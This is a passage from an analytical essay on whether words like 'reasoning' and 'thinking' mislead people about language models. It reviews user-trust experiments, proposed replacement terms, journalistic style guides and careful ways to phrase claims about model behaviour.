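In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the intermediate tokens accepted practically the same share of wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, and participants who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer. Only the one-sided argument raised that share, by about 4 percentage points. Palod and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that intermediate tokens and summaries make users more likely to accept incorrect answers than the answer alone does,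 but the results don't support that claim.

The last column of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, which was highest when participants saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to tell right answers from wrong ones from the answer alone. Even so, adding the tokens reduced false trust in this sample.

The groups were too small for firm conclusions in either direction. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. None of the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers is clearly more than chance. People who saw the tokens accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. That is suggestive, but the calculation treats several answers from the same person as independent and doesn't adjust for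 comparing several groups.

Participants who saw the tokens R1 produced for a wrong answer still accepted the answer more than half the time, so the tokens were a poor warning. Palod and colleagues suspect that the tokens persuade people because they resemble an expert's working. In the group that saw the tokens, participants accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they said the tokens had helped them understand how the AI got there, and 35.6 per cent when they said the tokens hadn't. Their judgments were less accurate when they found the tokens helpful, at 55.8 per cent compared with 66.7 per cent when they didn't. The tokens may have persuaded them, but participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so those who had already accepted it may have been more inclined to call the tokens helpful.

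Participants' sense of understanding also did not reliably indicate where the text came from. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the intermediate tokens. But R1 had generated the tokens before its answer, while a different model had written the arguments afterwards.

Earlier work supports the general worry better than this experiment does. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. That study used general knowledge questions and did not test the intermediate tokens of reasoning models.

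### Describing a machine and talking to one

Inie and colleagues changed how a product was described, while Palod and colleagues changed what the system's users saw. Inie and colleagues distinguish anthropomorphisation by description, which they studied, from anthropomorphisation by design, such as a human-like voice or a chatbot that calls itself "I". A company controls both the description and the design of its product, while a journalist controls only the description.

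People can attribute a mind to something without reading any description of it. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people watched shapes such as triangles and circles move around a screen and interpreted the movements as pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. They also discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users attributed understanding to it because of superficial cues in its replies. They compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that people may have this impression even when they know they are talking to a computer.

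A robot's physical presence can add to the effect. Inie and colleagues describe an experiment by Vollmer and others in which a group of robots all gave the same wrong answers to a simple visual task, and children aged seven to nine tended to repeat them. Because the children were responding to what robots did in the room, the result isn't evidence about how newspapers should describe robots.

If chatbot design has a strong effect of its own, changing the vocabulary of news articles may do little for people who use chatbots every day. Vocabulary and design could also reinforce each other, because someone who has read that a model reasons may be more likely to see reasoning in its replies. To separate the two effects, researchers could describe the same system to some participants as reasoning and to others as generating text, then have half of each group use a conversational version and the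 other half an impersonal one.

A "thinking" label above a model's intermediate tokens both describes the text and is part of the product. Palod and colleagues didn't test such labels. Their comparison shows the combined effect of everything in the intermediate tokens, including the useful mathematics and the phrases that sound like a person. A study could isolate the label's effect by showing all participants the same tokens, under the heading "Thinking" for half the participants and "Text generated before the answer" for the rest.

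### Does vocabulary alone cause harm?

The claim that vocabulary alone harms readers is plausible but has no direct support. For the word "reasons" to cause harm by itself, it has to change what a reader believes about the system, and that belief has to lead to a worse decision. Inie and colleagues tested something close to the first step and found no general effect, though describing a product as thinking or knowing had a modest effect in their first study. Palod and colleagues measured decisions but did not vary the vocabulary. Neither experiment shows that a cognitive verb led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

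The evidence doesn't show that vocabulary is harmless either. Participants in Inie and colleagues' study read a few short product descriptions, while the public has spent years reading about machines that think. Repeated exposure might have effects that a short survey can't detect. It might also have changed how participants understood even the neutral descriptions, which would make the effects of the two versions harder to tell apart.

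Critics also predict different harms. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji worry that human-like descriptions shift blame away from companies, but Inie and colleagues asked about trust and output, so their null result doesn't count against that worry. LaCroix and colleagues assume that most people outside the field understand "reasoning" in its ordinary sense. One could test this assumption by asking readers what they think a "reasoning model" can do and comparing their answers with its actual performance. Neither AnthroScore nor a preference between two products can test it.

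A direct test of the effect on decisions would have to be much larger than Palod and colleagues' experiment. Suppose people accept 54 per cent of wrong answers under a neutral heading and 59 per cent under the heading "Thinking". To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 1,540 judgments of wrong answers under each heading. With four wrong answers per person, each group would need about 385 people, or more if each person's judgments tend to be similar.

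## Other ways to word a claim about a model's reasoning

Writers who want to avoid "the model reasons" can choose from several replacements. A good replacement avoids untested implications while still conveying what is known about the model. Most proposals are better at avoiding those implications than at conveying what is known.

### "Inference"

Højer suggests that "inference" could replace almost every "reasoning" in his paper. He likes the word because it has no psychological connotations and is well defined in statistics and machine learning. But it means different things in the two fields. In statistics it means generalising from a sample, as when a statistician polls 1,000 voters to estimate how the whole country will vote. In machine learning it usually means prediction, and engineers call any run of a trained model inference. In everyday use, someone who sees a wet umbrella in the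 hall infers that it is raining, and most people would call that reasoning.

To an ordinary reader, "the model inferred that a receipt was missing" sounds as mental as "the model reasoned". In the engineers' sense, "the model performed inference" is true every time the model runs, whether it gives $18 or $26 for Janet's eggs. Højer has to add adjectives to separate good outputs from bad ones. He describes the goal as "logical and systematic inference", which is very close to the definition of reasoning he started with.

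### Naming the text

Kambhampati and colleagues call the process "intermediate token generation" and the text a "derivational trace", whether a person, a solver or a model wrote it. The first term is exact, and anyone with the text can count the tokens. It works for claims about the text, but not for claims about steps that leave no text, such as Claude's step from Dallas to Texas.

"Derivational trace" is less neutral than intended because it suggests that the model derived its answer through the steps in the text. Maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues cast doubt on this. The group also uses human verbs, describing R1 as babbling and mumbling. These make the model sound foolish, whereas "thinking" makes it sound clever.

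### Naming the people

Bender and Inie would rewrite the whole sentence. They advise writers to describe what people use a system to do, and to ask what it is "good for" instead of "good at", since "good at" suggests a skill. "The model is good at reading contracts" might become "Lawyers use the model to turn a 40-page contract into a one-page summary". They followed up in June 2026 with a guide in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In a passage reposted in *Buttondown on How to talk about AI*, they recommend presenting algorithms as tools or products that people use. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, prefers "products" because it reminds readers that companies sell these systems for profit.

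The sentence about the lawyers makes it clear who is using the model, but it would be true even if the summaries left out half the contract, because people sometimes use tools that work badly. A claim that a model is "good for" a task therefore needs a success rate as much as a claim that it is "good at" the task.

The guide suggests replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". This term describes a system as unverified whether or not anyone has verified it. Freire and colleagues consider "agent" appropriate for systems that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy.

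Tech Policy Press' *Choosing Our Words Carefully* describes the rules of Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school. She wants writers to name the company behind a product and to point out what they can't understand because a company or government hasn't been open. A report on GPT-6 Astra's game scores could add that OpenAI has not published what it trained the model on, and readers would learn more from that than from a different verb.

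### Barreiro's lexicon

Barreiro (2026), in *Quando as Máquinas “Pensam”* ("When machines 'think'"), proposes a list of replacements for Portuguese. She collected the original phrases by hand from research papers, technical documentation and popular articles. She did not sample systematically, so the list doesn't show how common the phrases are. These are some of its entries in English:

| Usual phrase | Barreiro's replacement | Problem |
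|---|---|---|
| The model thinks | The system executes algorithmic operations | True of every program, including a spellchecker |
| The AI reasons | The system applies statistical inference | True of good and bad answers alike |
| The model decides | The system selects the most probable output | False when the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities |
| The model knows | The model encodes regularities in its training data | Also covers a common mistake that the model has picked up |
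| The AI hallucinates | The model generates output that the available data doesn't support | The writer has to say which data |

The replacement for "hallucinates" is better than the original, because it tells a reader what to check.

Barreiro also discusses a logic problem: if João is taller than Maria and Maria is taller than Ana, who is the shortest? She writes that a correct answer comes from applying learned patterns and not from conscious reasoning. Consciousness aside, the replacement wording "applying learned patterns" doesn't distinguish between a model that has stored many sentences about three people's heights and one that has learned to put any number of people in order. A tester could tell them apart by asking about nine people in a jumbled sequence.

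People who want to avoid human terms disagree about which terms those are. Barreiro replaces "understands" with "identifies patterns in the text", but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) lists "the system identifies the problem" as anthropomorphic in its instructions to a language model that searched for such phrases. The paper considers "the model outputs an answer" less anthropomorphic than "the model answers the question". The language model was also instructed not to flag a phrase merely because the AI system is the grammatical subject, whereas Tucker would attribute agency only to people.

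### Keeping "reasoning" and stating what it means

A writer can also keep the word and give its operational definition. Lawrence and Maasch, who define reasoning as exact rule application, provide a checklist of 23 items for research on AI reasoning. The main ones ask researchers to:

- define reasoning operationally for the problem at hand, as a process distinct from its output, and identify its rules, beliefs and evidence
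- describe how the system selects its steps and where its rules come from
- state whether each new belief provably comes from exact rule application, or offer a hypothesis if there is no proof
- justify each test as a measure of reasoning in the defined sense, and measure the quality of the process as well as the output
- state whether anything guarantees that the written steps reflect the internal process
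- show that the process is useful and goes beyond an ordinary run of a model
- avoid misleading claims, especially in titles, abstracts, marketing and reports for the public.

Lawrence and Maasch want researchers and marketing staff to stop using "reasoning" for systems that fall short of their standard, and to write about the emulation of reasoning instead.

For a commercial model, the answer to several of these items is "we don't know", because nobody has worked out which rules the network applies. Saying so in print would be useful. But anyone who followed the advice strictly could hardly ever use the word "reasoning" about such a model, even with good evidence that it usually follows a rule. They would need a weaker standard, which the checklist allows if they justify it.

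For example, a researcher could write: "Here, a model reasons about addition if it correctly answers at least 85 per cent of fresh two-digit sums in base 9. We make no claim about how it does so." By this definition, GPT-4 reasoned about addition when its prompt contained 16 worked examples but not when it contained none. The definition covers only output, so it doesn't satisfy the checklist, but it makes clear what "reasons" means.

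A title has no room for a definition, so it needs plainer wording. Wei and colleagues claimed in their title that chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning. They could have used a duller title, such as "Writing out steps raises language models' scores on maths problems", which needs no caveat.

### Style guides

Journalists rarely have room for a definition, and their style guides mostly tell them to avoid human terms. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, added a chapter on AI to its stylebook in August 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that a committee was meeting monthly to discuss AI and that the agency expected to update the guidance. In the agency's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir summarised the main advice, which is not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them, and to remember that the people who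 build them have their own biases and aims.

AP Stylebook's *AI* entries justify their advice on the grounds that the systems "do not have thoughts or feelings" but can give the impression that they do. The claim about thoughts takes a side in a dispute that depends on how "thought" is defined. The advice would have a firmer basis in the fact that reporters can usually find out what a model did, but not what went on inside it.

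The May 2026 edition of the AP Stylebook has a new entry on "AI agent". Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that the entry allows the term for systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the specific use. This advice is better than a ban because writers who follow it give readers specific information.

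Teachers and doctors get similar advice. An opinion piece in BJGP Life, a blog for general practitioners, recommends avoiding personifying language because it reinforces unhelpful intuitions about what AI tools can do. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education* advises teachers to tell children that a smart speaker receives input, processes the data and produces an output, rather than that it "listens" and "understands". That wording is accurate, but it is general enough to describe a doorbell too. A child who is told that the speaker "listens" at least learns that the microphone is on. "The microphone picks up what you say, and the company's software turns it into text" would keep that information without the human verb.

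### "The model plans its rhymes"

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for a rhyme word were often active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the line that ended in that word. "The model plans its rhymes" is a natural summary. The table gives three more careful versions.

| Wording | What it predicts | What would refute it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: "Given a first line, Claude usually writes a second line that rhymes and makes sense." | The same will happen with new first lines | A fresh sample in which most second lines don't rhyme or don't make sense | Whether the rhyme word was settled before the line began |
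| Internal computation: "Before the second line begins, Claude's internal activity often represents a possible last word, and this influences the words leading up to it." | Changing that activity at the line break will change the ending and the words before it | The change has no effect, or affects only the last word | How reliably Claude rhymes and whether the verse is any good |
| No mental verbs: "The software generated a second line, one token at a time, and it rhymed." | Nothing about any other poem | A saved copy of the output that doesn't rhyme | Both the reliability and the early choice of a rhyme word |

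Reading more poems can't confirm the claim about internal computation, because a model might write half a line without having planned its ending, then find a rhyme that fits, and the line could look just as good.

The version without mental verbs is the safest and least informative, and it can also mislead. A reader told that the software generated the line one token at a time may conclude that nothing about the ending was settled in advance, although the experiment showed otherwise.

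"Plans" conveys the main finding in one word, but it also suggests that Claude compared several endings and chose the best, which the experiment didn't show. A writer can keep the verb and limit what it implies: "Claude often plans its rhymes, in the sense that a rhyme word is active inside the model before the line begins."

"The model thought for two minutes" can be rewritten in the same ways. As a claim about behaviour, it might become "The model gets more questions like this right when it can generate text for two minutes". This is false if the score is the same with a ten-second limit, and it leaves out whether the extra time helped on this occasion. As a claim about internal computation, it might become "The answer depended on the text that the model generated in those two minutes". This is false if the answer stays the same whatever text a researcher puts in, and it leaves out whether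 the steps were correct. Without mental verbs, the sentence is "The answer appeared after two minutes". Timing the response could show this to be false, but the sentence leaves out whether the model used the time for anything.

None of these versions mentions effort. Kambhampati and colleagues cite cognitive scientists who compared the effort of thinking in people with the number of tokens a model generates, and other researchers who disputed the comparison. They also point out that companies charge for intermediate tokens even when they don't display them. At $10 per million tokens, 6,000 of them would cost 6 cents, and a customer may find that figure more useful than the two minutes.

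### Which details each reader needs

Careful wording can be short enough for ordinary use, because no single reader needs every qualification. GPT-4's addition in base 9 is an example.

A specialist may want to repeat the test, so the claim should include the test conditions: "With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 88.4 per cent of two-digit sums in base 9 right after 16 worked examples, and 38.6 per cent without examples." Lin recommends always specifying the software around the model, its tools and the method for picking tokens. A paper can give these details once and then use a short term for the whole setup.

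A journalist can leave out the settings and the decimals: "Researchers found that GPT-4 could usually add in an unfamiliar number system, but only with the help of worked examples." The words "researchers found" should stay because readers will want to know whether a claim comes from independent testers or from the company selling the model. The clause about examples should also stay because the claim is misleading without it.

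A firm choosing bookkeeping software needs to know how well it handles the firm's own invoices, not how well it does arithmetic in base 9. A useful claim would be "The version we would be buying handled 97 of 100 of our own invoices correctly, and the three errors all involved two currencies". The firm also needs to know who pays for the errors. "Our software reasons about invoices" is shorter, but it doesn't help the firm decide.

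Precise wording can also be short. "AI proves theorem" is a shorter headline than "AI reasons its way to theorem", and mathematicians agree on how to check a proof. Verbs such as "add", "translate" and "sort" are also short, and people can check the results. A chatbot's status line with room for a single word could read "Working" instead of "Thinking", since people already use "working" for ordinary machines.
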